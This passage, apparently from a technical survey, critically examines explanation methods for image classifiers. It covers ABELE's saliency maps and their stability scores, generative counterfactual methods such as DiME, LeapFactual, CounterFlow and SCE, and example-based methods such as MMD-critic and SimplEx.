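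A low score is weak evidence of a good explanation, because an explanation that never changes gets a perfect zero. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make this point about all variants of the measure. They therefore pair it with a second one. If $I$ is a random change to the image, such as the removal of a patch, and $e(x)$ the explanation, then

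$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top e(x) - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right].$$

The first term is the score drop that the explanation predicts, and the rest is the actual drop. A map of zeros is perfectly stable, but if every change lowers the score by 0.5, its infidelity is 0.25. This test does not apply to ABELE's map as it stands, because the map's values are differences in brightness and do not predict a score.

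*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a possible trade-off in which making an explanation less sensitive also makes it less faithful. This is not inevitable, as Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing, which averages explanations over a small neighbourhood of the image, improved both measures in most cases. The Lipschitz table alone does not show whether ABELE's greater stability made it less faithful.

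The maps also need a common scale, and it is doubtful that they had one. In Guidotti and colleagues' examples, LIME marks whole regions as either positive or negative. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, identifies this binary marking as a source of instability. If noise moves the weight of a 40-pixel region from 0.01 to −0.01, a map that uses the weights as pixel values changes by $0.02\sqrt{40} \approx 0.13$. A map that uses +1 and −1 instead changes by $2\sqrt{40} \approx 12.6$, a hundred times as much. Guidotti and colleagues do not say which kind of map they scored.

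ABELE's own scores are puzzling too. They attribute its resilience to the autoencoder, which can remove noise from images. Noise may indeed have little effect on the latent code, and then the exemplars stay much the same. But the map subtracts these exemplars from the noisy image. If $\delta$ is the noise and $m(x)$ the pixel-by-pixel median of the exemplars, the map changes by

$$s(x + \delta) - s(x) = \delta - \left[m(x + \delta) - m(x)\right].$$

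If the autoencoder removes the noise completely and the exemplars use the same random draws, the bracket is zero, so all of the noise appears in the map and the ratio is exactly 1. A ratio of 0.380 would require exemplars that reproduce most of the noise, which a decoder with four inputs cannot do for random specks. The most likely explanation is that the maps and the images are on different scales. In that case, the scale largely determines ABELE's score, and the classifier has little effect. This fits ABELE's scores under noise, which were 0.371 for the forest and 0.380 for the network on MNIST, and 0.453 and 0.455 respectively on Fashion-MNIST.

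The size of the noise is also unclear. Guidotti and colleagues state a search radius of 0.1, but on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white moves the image by a distance of 1. They must have measured distance differently or exceeded the radius.

Even if the scores were sound, someone debugging the classifier might not want the noise removed. If a few specks lower a network's score for "nine" from 0.99 to 0.60 and the encoder drops them, the tree and the exemplars won't show that the specks were the cause.

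Guidotti and colleagues also measured what they call coherence by running the same calculation on pairs of similar real images. For the MNIST network, ABELE again scored 0.380 and LIME 1.475, almost the same as under noise. For the forest, both had higher values than under noise, 0.568 for ABELE and 2.593 for LIME. The same doubts about scale apply.

### Comparisons since 2019

No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which shares authors with the ABELE paper, reports running times as orders of magnitude. One ABELE explanation took about 2,000 seconds on MNIST and 1,800 on CIFAR-10, while LIME took about 1 and 10 seconds. Averaging 180 LIME explanations would take as long as one ABELE explanation on CIFAR-10 and would reduce LIME's sampling error by a factor of about 13. The 2019 comparison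 did not account for this difference in running time.

With 2,048 samples per image, Tan and colleagues measured a consistently higher $R^2$ for GLIME, a variant of LIME, than for LIME itself, although their version of LIME gives most samples almost no weight. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, two other variants, US-LIME and ALIME, improve both local fidelity and stability. Like ABELE's genetic search, US-LIME selects samples close to both the image and the decision boundary. So part of ABELE's advantage may come from where it looks for neighbours, and a linear surrogate could get the same benefit from similar samples.

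### From digits to skin lesions

The most demanding application of ABELE so far is to photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 challenge, which has 25,331 labelled images in eight classes. Metta and colleagues used ABELE to explain a ResNet-50 network. The network's balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged over the classes, was 0.838 on the fifth of the images they set aside for validation, but 0.488 on the official test set. They suggest that lesions outside the eight classes lowered the test score.

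Besides growing the autoencoder from tiny images to full-sized ones, they added Gaussian noise to the input images and trained the autoencoder to restore the clean versions. They also added noise to the discriminator's inputs. To prevent mode collapse, they gave the discriminator a whole batch of codes at once, so that it could reject batches whose codes were too similar. They increased the discriminator's layers from 500 to 3,000 neurons as the image size grew. To compensate for the shortage of rare lesions, they made extra training images by altering existing ones.

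The resulting RMSE ranged from 0.08 for the most common class to 0.24 for the rarest. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 here, these values equal about 20 and 61 on the scale of the earlier experiments, so the copies of the rarest lesions are less accurate than those of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the reconstruction error in the saliency map is correspondingly large. Metta and colleagues still listed complex and rare lesions as an open problem in 2024.

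For one mole, Metta and colleagues list the labels of the neighbours that ABELE generated: 41 moles, 26 benign keratoses, 18 basal cell carcinomas, 11 dermatofibromas and 4 actinic keratoses. If these are counts and not percentages, ABELE fitted the tree to 100 examples, each described by 256 latent numbers. With so many numbers, some will separate a small class by chance, so high fidelity on these examples would be weak evidence of high fidelity on new ones. The paper does not report the tree's fidelity.

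Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2023) tested the saliency maps in *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis*. They measured insertion and deletion on 200 images for LIME, ABELE, and LORE applied to image regions.

| | LIME | LORE | ABELE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.736 | 0.711 | 0.461 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.417 | 0.471 | 0.748 |
| Insertion minus deletion | −0.319 | −0.240 | 0.287 |

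ABELE does clearly better than LIME on both tests, which Metta and colleagues attribute to its finer-grained maps. However, LIME's results are so poor that they raise doubts about the comparison. A random ranking would have a difference of about zero, so LIME's ranking was much worse than chance.

LIME's ranking scores badly but still contains information. Removing the least important pixels first produces the same images as inserting the most important ones first, in reverse order. If both tests use the same fill, reversing a ranking therefore swaps its deletion and insertion areas. LIME's reversed ranking would have a deletion area of 0.417 and an insertion area of 0.736, and the difference of 0.319 would be slightly better than ABELE's. This pattern could result from a reversed sign in the evaluation, or from LIME using a different replacement colour from the test. Testing a random ranking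 as a control, or running LIME with a second replacement colour, would help identify the cause.

It is also unclear why ABELE's ranking should work. The map's formula has not changed since 2019, when positive and negative values marked what could change without affecting the label. Metta and colleagues now colour areas brown if they contribute positively to the classification and green if they contribute negatively, but a positive value still means only that the original is brighter than the exemplars.

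Finally, Metta and colleagues used the autoencoder to look for structure in the dataset. They projected the 256-number codes onto a plane, preserving the distances between them as far as possible, and trained a random forest on the two coordinates. The forest distinguished melanoma from benign keratosis with 85.6% accuracy and from ordinary moles with 78.5%. Based on the class sizes implied by the performance table in their 2024 paper, always choosing the larger class would be right in about 65% of cases in the first comparison and 74% in the second, so the codes barely separate melanomas from moles. Because the autoencoder learned without the classifier, the separation describes the photographs and would be the same even if the classifier confused every melanoma with a mole.

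## Do better image generators give more faithful transformations?

ABELE reconstructs a digit from four numbers, and its reconstructions are rough. Newer generators produce faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that look like photographs. A sharper generator makes better reconstructions, but whether the generated images explain the classifier still depends on which changes they show.

### Searching the latent space

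Most methods look for a latent code whose image gets another label and still resembles the original. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, write this search as the minimisation of

$$\mathcal{L}(z') = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\left(f(G(z')),\, y'\right) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}\left(G(z),\, G(z')\right).$$

Here $z$ is the code of the original image, $z'$ is the code that the search adjusts, $G$ is the generator, $y'$ is the target label, and $f$ now returns the scores of all labels. The class term is large when the target label has a low score. The distance term grows as the new image becomes less like the generator's copy of the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

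If $\lambda$, the weight on the distance term, is too large, the label does not change. Suppose the code $z'$ is a single number, equal to 0 for the original image, and the target label's score is $1/(1+e^{-10(z'-1)})$, which passes one half at $z' = 1$. The class term is the negative logarithm of this score, and the distance term is $z'^2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the minimum is at $z' = 1.20$, where the target label scores 0.88. With $\lambda = 5$, the minimum is at $z' = 0.84$, where the target label scores 0.16, too low to change the label.

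The generator limits the search to images it can produce. Without this limit, the search changes pixels directly and usually ends at an adversarial example, an image with faint added noise that fools the classifier. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) shows a portrait that a network confidently labels "blond" after such a change. The network does respond to this noise, but a person can learn nothing about hair from it. Restricting the search to realistic images makes the result readable but leaves out part of the classifier's behaviour.

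Realistic images can still reveal unwanted shortcuts. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square. If a classifier relies on size, a counterfactual image would show a larger square or a smaller circle.

### Equal latent steps, unequal pictures

The generator's Jacobian $J$ is a matrix with a row for every pixel and a column for every latent number. Each entry gives the rate at which the pixel changes with the number. A small latent step $\delta z$ changes the image by about $J\,\delta z$, whose squared length is

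$$\|J\,\delta z\|^2 = \delta z^\top J^\top J\,\delta z.$$

The matrix $J^\top J$ is a metric, which converts small steps in latent space into distances between images. If it is diagonal with entries 25 and 0.04, a step of 0.1 in the first latent number moves the image by 0.5, and a step of 0.1 in the second moves it by 0.02.

The decoder's Jacobian varies across the latent space, so equal steps along a straight line can change the image by very different amounts. Suppose that after a fraction $t$ of the line, a fraction $t^4$ of the image's total change has occurred. Four equal latent steps then account for 0.4%, 6%, 25% and 68% of the change. A viewer would see three similar drawings and then a sudden jump, and might attribute the jump to the classifier even though the decoder caused it.

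Placing the three intermediate drawings at 0.71, 0.84 and 0.93 of the way would even out the steps. But the line may still cross codes that decode to odd-looking images. A curved path can avoid them, and the metric gives its length in image space:

$$\text{length} = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot{z}_t^\top J^\top J\,\dot{z}_t}\;dt.$$

*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2024) argues that ignoring the decoder's curvature can produce unnatural series. The paper derives its metric from both the decoder and the classifier, so the metric also reflects how the classifier responds along the path. The experiments use tabular data, so they do not show how much the curved paths would improve explanations of images.

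Equal steps in pixel values do not always look equal to people. Dombrowski and colleagues note that slightly rotating a digit changes many pixels, although people would consider the change tiny.

### Requested scores and single style numbers

Progressive Exaggeration, a method by Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), spaces the series by the classifier's score. Its generator takes an image $x$ and a requested score $\alpha$ and draws a version of the image that should get this score. According to *DISSECT* (2021), training combines three aims:

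- **Realism.** The generator trains against a discriminator, as in ABELE's autoencoder, but this one judges finished images instead of codes. Such a pair of networks is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.
- **The right score.** The penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\alpha\,\|\,f(G(x,\alpha)))$ grows with the gap between the requested and the actual score. If the request is 0.8 and the classifier returns 0.6, the penalty is 0.09.
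- **Closeness.** The penalty $\|x - G(x, f(x))\|_1$ teaches the generator to return the original image when the requested score is the one it already has.

For an image that scores 0.1, the user can request versions that score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If training has worked, even the early images, made well before the label changes, show what the classifier responds to. The steps can still look uneven, because the classifier's score may rise from 0.1 to 0.9 over a barely visible change.

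*DISSECT* points out that the method finds only one path to another label. If either darker hair or a beard would change the label, the user sees one of these changes or a mixture of both. The generator is also trained together with one particular classifier, so it must be retrained to explain another.

StylEx, which Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues proposed in *Explaining in Style* (2021), separates the changes it makes to an image. Its generator has many style coordinates, numbers that each control some aspect of the generated image. After training, StylEx adjusts one coordinate at a time, measures how much the classifier's score changes, and keeps the coordinates with the largest effects. It shows the user a pair of images for each one.

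A GAN trained only on images may not learn to draw what the classifier uses, such as the subtle signs of a disease. StylEx therefore gives the generator the score its image should get, and penalises $\mathrm{KL}(f(x')\,\|\,f(x))$, which measures the difference between the scores of the rebuilt image $x'$ and the original $x$. Because this penalty compares only the scores, a generator that cannot draw a watermark might reach the right score by drawing something else the classifier responds to.

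If either of two features is enough for the label, a search that changes one coordinate at a time finds neither. Leave-one-out has the same weakness.

### Invertible generators

Dombrowski and colleagues use a normalizing flow, a network that turns every image into a code of the same length and can reverse the calculation exactly. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the code of the image, $z = G^{-1}(x)$.
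2. Calculate how the target label's score changes with each latent number.
3. Move the code a little in the direction that raises the score.
4. Decode and classify the result, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.99.

There is no distance term. The result stays close to the original only because the search starts there and stops at the threshold.

To first order, one step of size $\eta$ changes the image by

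$$\delta x = \eta\,J J^\top \nabla f,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the target score with respect to the pixels. A direct search in pixel space would change it by $\eta\,\nabla f$. The matrix $JJ^\top$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the metric $J^\top J$, namely the squares of the singular values of $J$. These are the factors by which the generator stretches or shrinks latent steps in different directions.

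Take an image with two directions of change. One leads to other realistic images and has a singular value of 1, while the other leads to unrealistic noise and has a singular value of 0.01. If the score rises equally fast in both, the gradient is $(1, 1)$ and a direct search moves equally far in both. In latent space the gradient becomes $J^\top \nabla f = (1, 0.01)$. Decoding the step multiplies its second entry by 0.01 again, so the image moves by

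$$\eta\,(1,\; 0.0001).$$

The step toward noise is ten thousand times smaller than in the direct search. Even if the score rose 100 times faster toward noise than toward realistic images, the image would still move 100 times farther in the realistic direction.

A well-trained flow has small singular values in unrealistic directions because its latent numbers all have a standard deviation of 1, while real images hardly vary in those directions. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the squares of these singular values go to zero as this variation does. They prove a similar theorem for autoencoders and GANs, under the stronger assumption that the generator can generate all of the data.

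However, their experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each number. On its first step, Adam changes every latent number by about the same amount. If the latent numbers line up with the two directions in the example, the image moves by $(1, 0.01)$ times the step size, so the noise shrinks by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

They tested the effect on points along a helix in three-dimensional space, where one can calculate the distance to the data exactly. Across 1,000 searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for direct search and 0.01 for latent search. On MNIST, their method turned a four into a nine by closing the gap at the top, and kept the slant and stroke width. On chest X-rays, changing "healthy" to "enlarged heart" mostly brightened the centre of the image.

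A flow needs a lot of memory because every layer is as large as the image, so for faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Dombrowski and colleagues used a GAN and searched for a code that approximately reproduced each photograph. With a smaller GAN, the copies were sometimes missing an arm or had an altered background. Dombrowski and colleagues also shrank the large faces to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying them, so each pixel the classifier received covered 256 pixels of the larger image. Much of the fine detail visible in these counterfactuals therefore cannot have affected the label.

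### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it can produce a new picture in many small steps. If one adds only some noise to a photograph, the model restores a similar picture, and a classifier can steer what it restores. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, describe how several methods do this. DiME works as follows:

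1. Add noise to the photograph.
2. Remove the noise completely to get a clean estimate.
3. Compute which change to the clean estimate would raise the target label's score.
4. Use this gradient to adjust the noisy image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the classifier gives the result the target label.

The clean estimate is needed because an ordinary classifier scores noisy images unreliably, but producing it is slow. With 60 noise levels, a full clean-up from each level would take $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ denoising steps. FastDiME estimates the clean image in a single step and is roughly 20 times faster.

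ACE creates an adversarial example and passes it through a diffusion model, which removes the parts that look like noise and keeps the rest. DVCE also uses a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial noise, and adjusts the second classifier's gradient where it disagrees with the gradient of the classifier under study. The resulting picture may therefore partly reflect what the second classifier responds to.

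### Label changes, closeness and realism

LeapFactual can explain a classifier without using its gradients. It first trains a flow in the latent space of an ordinary image generator, using the classifier's label for each training image. To explain a digit labelled "four", it runs the flow part of the way backward under the label "four", which removes some of what is typical of fours, and then forward under "nine". It repeats this "leap" until the classifier labels the digit "nine". An optional second phase then makes the digit a more typical nine.

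Cao and colleagues compared it with a gradient search in latent space and with a generator conditioned on the label. They used Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with measured shape properties, and a classifier with 96.6% accuracy. The table gives averages over five runs, and the last two columns show the relative change in the digit's area and stroke thickness.

| | Target label reached | Change in area | Change in thickness |
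|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 82.8% | 0.248 | 0.172 |
| Conditional generator | 94.2% | 0.256 | 0.086 |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 0.167 | 0.081 |
| LeapFactual with second phase | 99.1% | 0.230 | 0.090 |

LeapFactual changed the label more often than the gradient search and altered the digits less. The ideal change is not zero, though, because some digits need more ink than others. Cao and colleagues attribute the gradient search's failures to gradients that fade before the code reaches the target region.

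With a classifier that separates "smiling face" from "face", LeapFactual reached the target label for 70.6% of 1,024 generated faces after five leaps and for 99.3% after 20. The perceptual distance (LPIPS) from the original rose only from 0.149 to 0.180, while the distance between random pairs of faces was 0.555.

The second phase can reduce faithfulness. Cao and colleagues call its results "reliable" because they look like true members of the target class even where the classifier draws the boundary in the wrong place. They tested this on galaxy images with a weak classifier (81.1% accuracy). Adding the ordinary counterfactuals to its training data lowered accuracy to 79.7%, while adding the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. The ordinary counterfactuals probably made poor training data because they lay on the weak classifier's mistaken boundary, but that would also make them the better images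 for finding its mistakes.

CounterFlow, from October 2026, works directly on pixels. In training, it pairs each image that the classifier assigns to one of two labels with a similar image from the other label, using an autoencoder to measure similarity. A network learns to move one image of each pair toward the other, with an extra penalty if the classifier doesn't give the result the target label. To explain a new image, the network moves it in 40 small steps.

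Sevellec and colleagues report that 99.6% of MNIST digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 photographs reached the target label with CounterFlow. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 99.0% for C3LT, an earlier GAN method, and 16% for FastDiME. CounterFlow's counterfactuals were also more realistic than C3LT's, with an FID to real images of the target class of 62.5 against 115.0 (lower is better). Their FID to real images of the original class was lower too, at 117.0 against 153.4, which Sevellec and colleagues interpret as closeness to the original. But FID compares whole sets of images, so a method could score well even if it turned each frog into a ship resembling a different frog.

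They also marked the classifier's label at each step of the transformation. In most of their examples, the label changed early, and the remaining steps made the picture more convincing as a member of the new class. Most of the visible difference between the original and final images was therefore not needed to change the label. Stopping at the first image with the new label would give a more faithful but less realistic counterfactual.

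Stability has received less attention. CounterFlow follows a fixed path after training, so two runs on the same image agree, but none of its five reported measures tests slightly altered images. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence on random methods. Bender and colleagues generated two counterfactuals for each face and compared the changes in 40 attributes, such as hair colour. For the label "smiling", the average cosine similarity was 0.81 for ACE, 0.61 for FastDiME and 0.58 for DiME, where 1 means changes in the same direction. They treat low similarity as desirable diversity, because an image can have several valid counterfactuals, but a user who sees only one gets an explanation that depends on the random seed.

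### Features that change together

A generator trained on the wolf and husky photographs would change the snow and the animal together, even if the classifier ignored one of them. The formula for the latent step shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose images vary in two features, the amount of snow and how wolf-like the animal looks. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. For a linear generator that fits these data perfectly, with independent latent numbers of standard deviation 1, $JJ^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the features. If the classifier responds only to snow, its gradient is $(1, 0)$, and the latent step is

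$$J J^\top \nabla f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The animal changes almost as much as the snow, although the classifier ignores the animal. A second classifier that responds only to the animal gives the step $(0.9, 1)$. The two steps have a cosine similarity of 0.994, so the user would see nearly the same transformation for two classifiers that share no features. A better generator does not help, because the correlation is real and the generator has learned it correctly.

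The same formula can also hide a cue that the classifier learned to use. If the classifier relies on a faint pattern left by one type of camera, and this pattern has a standard deviation of only 0.01 in the data, the latent step shrinks the pattern ten-thousandfold, just as it shrinks adversarial noise.

Methods that learn from the classifier's labels have a related problem. If all wolves in the training data stand in snow and no huskies do, a snow detector and a wolf detector give these images identical labels. LeapFactual's flow would therefore learn the same transformation from both, and the two explanations could differ only in when they stop. CounterFlow adds a penalty that uses the classifier's response to generated images, but it still learns from its training pairs to change the snow and the animal together.

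The problem also appears in practice. *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) criticises an earlier medical imaging method for adding changes unrelated to the decision. That method learned to make an image indistinguishable from randomly chosen images of the other class, so it also reproduced irrelevant differences between the images.

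Testing counterfactuals on an independent classifier cannot rule out changes to features that the original classifier doesn't use. Dombrowski and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same datasets and found that these classifiers assigned latent counterfactuals to the target class much more often than they did adversarial examples. This confirms that the images contain features typical of the class, but the original classifier may not use those features. A counterfactual that exposed a flaw specific to the original classifier would fail the test.

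### Tests with planted cues

If researchers plant a misleading cue in the training data, they know what a good explanation should reveal. Bender and colleagues did this in three ways. They added a copyright-like tag to portraits so that it correlated with smiling. They drew squares whose brightness correlated with that of the background, which led the classifier to rely on the background. They also selected tissue images from the Camelyon17 dataset so that all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign samples from another.

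They compared ACE, DiME and FastDiME with their own method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). SCE also searches with a diffusion model but follows the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier, trained to imitate the original. They reason that a classifier can have small, erratic variations even among realistic images, so restricting the search to such images does not fully prevent adversarial examples.

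The table gives results for ResNet-18 classifiers, in percent. "Confirmed" is the share of successful label changes that also change the label given by another imitation of the classifier. "Gain" is the share of the classifier's errors that disappear after a simulated user with perfect knowledge uses the counterfactuals to correct the training data.

| Planted cue | Method | Label changed | Confirmed | Gain |
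|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on portraits | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 37.8 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 69.6 |
| Background of squares | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | −3.3 |
| | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Hospital of tissue samples | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 7.0 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | −3.8 |
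| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 16.3 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 22.0 |

A high rate of label changes is weak evidence that an explanation is useful. DiME changed the label of 88.5% of the portraits with tags, but the imitation confirmed the change in only 11% of all attempts. Its counterfactuals removed just 3% of the classifier's errors.

All four methods used the same diffusion model implementation, so the large differences between them come mainly from the search. On the squares dataset, SCE needed both a good generator and a good search. When Bender and colleagues removed the smoothing from SCE, it changed only 2% of the labels. When they kept the smoothing but stopped filtering the gradient through the diffusion model, the gain fell from 93.4% to 32.8%.

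The confirmation rate probably favours SCE, because SCE follows the gradient of one imitation and the test uses another. A counterfactual also fails this test when it reveals a real quirk of the original classifier that the imitation lacks. The gain is better evidence because it depends on whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. SCE led on all three datasets, but its gain was only 22.0% on the tissue samples, the most realistic dataset. With a vision transformer in place of ResNet-18, its gain on the tagged portraits fell from 69.6% to 30.9%.

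Bender and colleagues developed SCE themselves, so independent tests would be more convincing. Planted cues are also relatively easy for a generator to draw. Success with a visible tag or a bright background is weak evidence that SCE would also succeed with a faint camera pattern or a cue missing from the generator's training images.

### Restoring regions and changing one attribute

Another way to check a counterfactual is to restore parts of the original image and query the classifier again. For the photograph of a wolf in snow, four images are enough to separate the animal from the background. A classifier that detects snow would give these labels:

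| Animal | Background | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original wolf | Original snow | wolf |
| Changed to husky | Snow removed | husky |
| Changed to husky | Original snow | wolf |
| Original wolf | Snow removed | husky |

The last two rows show that the label depends on the background, even though the generator changed both parts. The test works only for features in separate regions, so it cannot tell the effect of a lesion's colour from that of its texture. Pasting two images together can also leave a visible seam that affects the score.

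ACE and SCE build in such a restriction using RePaint, which restores selected regions to their original pixels. ACE does this once, after the search, while SCE does it at every step, so that the search for a label change stays within the remaining area. MaskDiME, a 2026 variant of DiME, uses the classifier's gradients to choose where changes may occur. These methods leave some regions unchanged, as the inpainting in LILI does, but they generate the new content with the aim of changing the label. They are less suitable when the change has to affect the whole picture, which is why Sevellec and colleagues left MaskDiME out of their comparison.

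Checking one attribute at a time can separate features that share a region, if the generator has a control for each. StylEx looks for such controls, though a coordinate that seems to lengthen hair may also soften the face, and the user has to notice this. Bender and colleagues measure how many attributes change by comparing the largest change with the average of the others:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of the other changes}}{\text{largest change}}.$$

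If one attribute changes by 2 and the others by 0.5 on average, the sparsity is 0.75. Pictures with high sparsity are easier to interpret, but sparsity can also be high when the one attribute that changes visibly is irrelevant and the label changed because of something the 40 attributes do not cover.

SCE also blocks changes it has already used and searches for a different counterfactual. For one portrait labelled "blond", Bender and colleagues show two counterfactuals, one with darker hair and one with an added beard. If the hair in the second picture is still blond, hair colour cannot explain the new label. The beard could explain it, but so could any other change the generator made to the face. Adding only the beard to the original photograph would test whether the beard is enough to change the label.

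## What can real example images show?

When a generator alters a face, the user cannot be sure what else changed along with the visible difference. Photographs from a dataset avoid this problem and keep details too fine for a decoder to reproduce. How much they explain depends on how the method chooses them.

### Typical images and unusual ones

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, proposed MMD-critic, the selector of prototypes and criticisms from the ABELE experiments. Jitkrittum (2017) sets out the procedure in slides on the paper, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* It needs a kernel $k(x, x')$, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. From $n$ images $x_i$, MMD-critic picks $m$ prototypes $z_j$ that make the following quantity small:

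$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j).$$

The first term is fixed. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many images, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other. MMD-critic adds one prototype at a time, always the one that helps most. For each remaining image $x$ it then computes

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j k(x, z_j)\right|,$$

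the gap between the image's average similarity to the dataset and its average similarity to the prototypes. Images with large gaps become criticisms, and an extra term keeps them varied.

Neither formula includes the classifier or the image being explained. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* therefore calls MMD-critic a "before the model" method. Kim and colleagues used a kernel on raw pixels for handwritten digits, so a user would get the same prototypes for every digit, whichever network had labelled it.

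To choose prototypes from photographs of dogs, one study compared the images using 2,048 numbers taken from a neural network. If those numbers came from the classifier being explained, the prototypes would depend on what it had learned. One could also select prototypes only from images that the classifier labels "nine", which would show what it typically accepts as a nine. Neither change would explain why the classifier labeled a particular image "nine".

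Their tests are also about the data. They measured how well a nearest-prototype classifier labels new images of digits. Guidotti and colleagues later ran the same kind of test with ABELE's exemplars. In a pilot study, four men sorted new photographs into groups such as species of fox.

### Neighbours in the classifier's feature space

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers at every layer before it computes the scores. Let $h = g(x)$ be the list at the last hidden layer. The classifier learned to compute $h$ in order to tell the labels apart, whereas ABELE's latent code comes from a separate autoencoder. A nearest-neighbour explanation retrieves the training images whose $h$ is closest to that of the image being explained, which requires access to the network's internals. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) finds neighbours at every layer and also uses them to estimate how well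 the training data support the prediction.

There are many ways to define "closest", and Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, put 14 of them through three tests:

- **Randomisation.** They ranked the training examples by similarity, once with the trained model and once with a model whose parameters were random. If the two rankings agree, the measure hardly depends on what the model has learned.
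- **Same class.** The most similar training example should carry the label that the model predicted.
- **Same subclass.** They merged a dataset's classes at random into two large ones and trained a model on these. For a correctly classified cat, the most similar example should then be a cat, even though a frog may have the same merged label.

The percentages below are averages over two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of data.

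| Similarity measure | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs (pixels, for images) | failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance over all hidden layers | failed | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Distance at the last hidden layer | passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Influence functions | passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Pixel distance fails the first test because it ignores the model. Distance at the last hidden layer passes, but retrieves an example of another class about one time in eight. Influence functions estimate how much the model's error on an image would grow if one training example were left out. They did badly because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for almost any image.

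Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients. The gradient of a training example is the direction in which learning from it would change the model's parameters, and the measure compares these directions. For a linear classifier they show that it equals

$$\cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x'),$$

where $r$ is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 for the example's label and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, the first factor is exactly 1 if the training example has the predicted label and −1 if it has the other one. Since brightness values are never negative, the second factor cannot be negative for images. The top example then has the predicted label whatever the classifier has learned. The near-perfect 99.6% is therefore partly built into the measure, and the subclass result is better evidence.

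Hanawa and colleagues regard the two class tests as checks of whether an explanation is convincing, and only the randomisation test as a check of whether it is faithful. If a classifier treated cats and frogs alike, a faithful explanation should return frogs for cats. In a preliminary check, they found that their models do capture the subclasses.

### SimplEx: an image as a weighted average

The nearest neighbour may still be far away, and a distance does not translate into a share of the score. SimplEx, the method of Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, rebuilds the image's internal representation from those of several known images. The user chooses these images, which form the corpus. If $h^c$ is the representation of corpus image $c$, SimplEx looks for the weights $w^c$ that minimise

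$$\left\| h - \sum_c w^c h^c \right\|, \qquad w^c \ge 0, \quad \sum_c w^c = 1.$$

The remaining error is the corpus residual. It is zero if $h$ lies within the convex hull of the corpus, the set of all such averages.

Suppose that the representation has two numbers and the corpus images lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their hull is a triangle. An image at (0.2, 0.3) lies inside it and gets the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, because

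$$0.5\,(0,0) + 0.2\,(1,0) + 0.3\,(0,1) = (0.2,\; 0.3).$$

An image at (0.8, 0.8) lies outside the triangle. The closest point in the triangle is (0.5, 0.5), with weights 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the residual is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.42$. Weights of −0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 would match the image exactly, but SimplEx rules out negative weights, which cannot be read as shares.

The weights carry over to the output if the step from $h$ to the scores is linear, as it is in most classification networks. With $y = Ah + b$,

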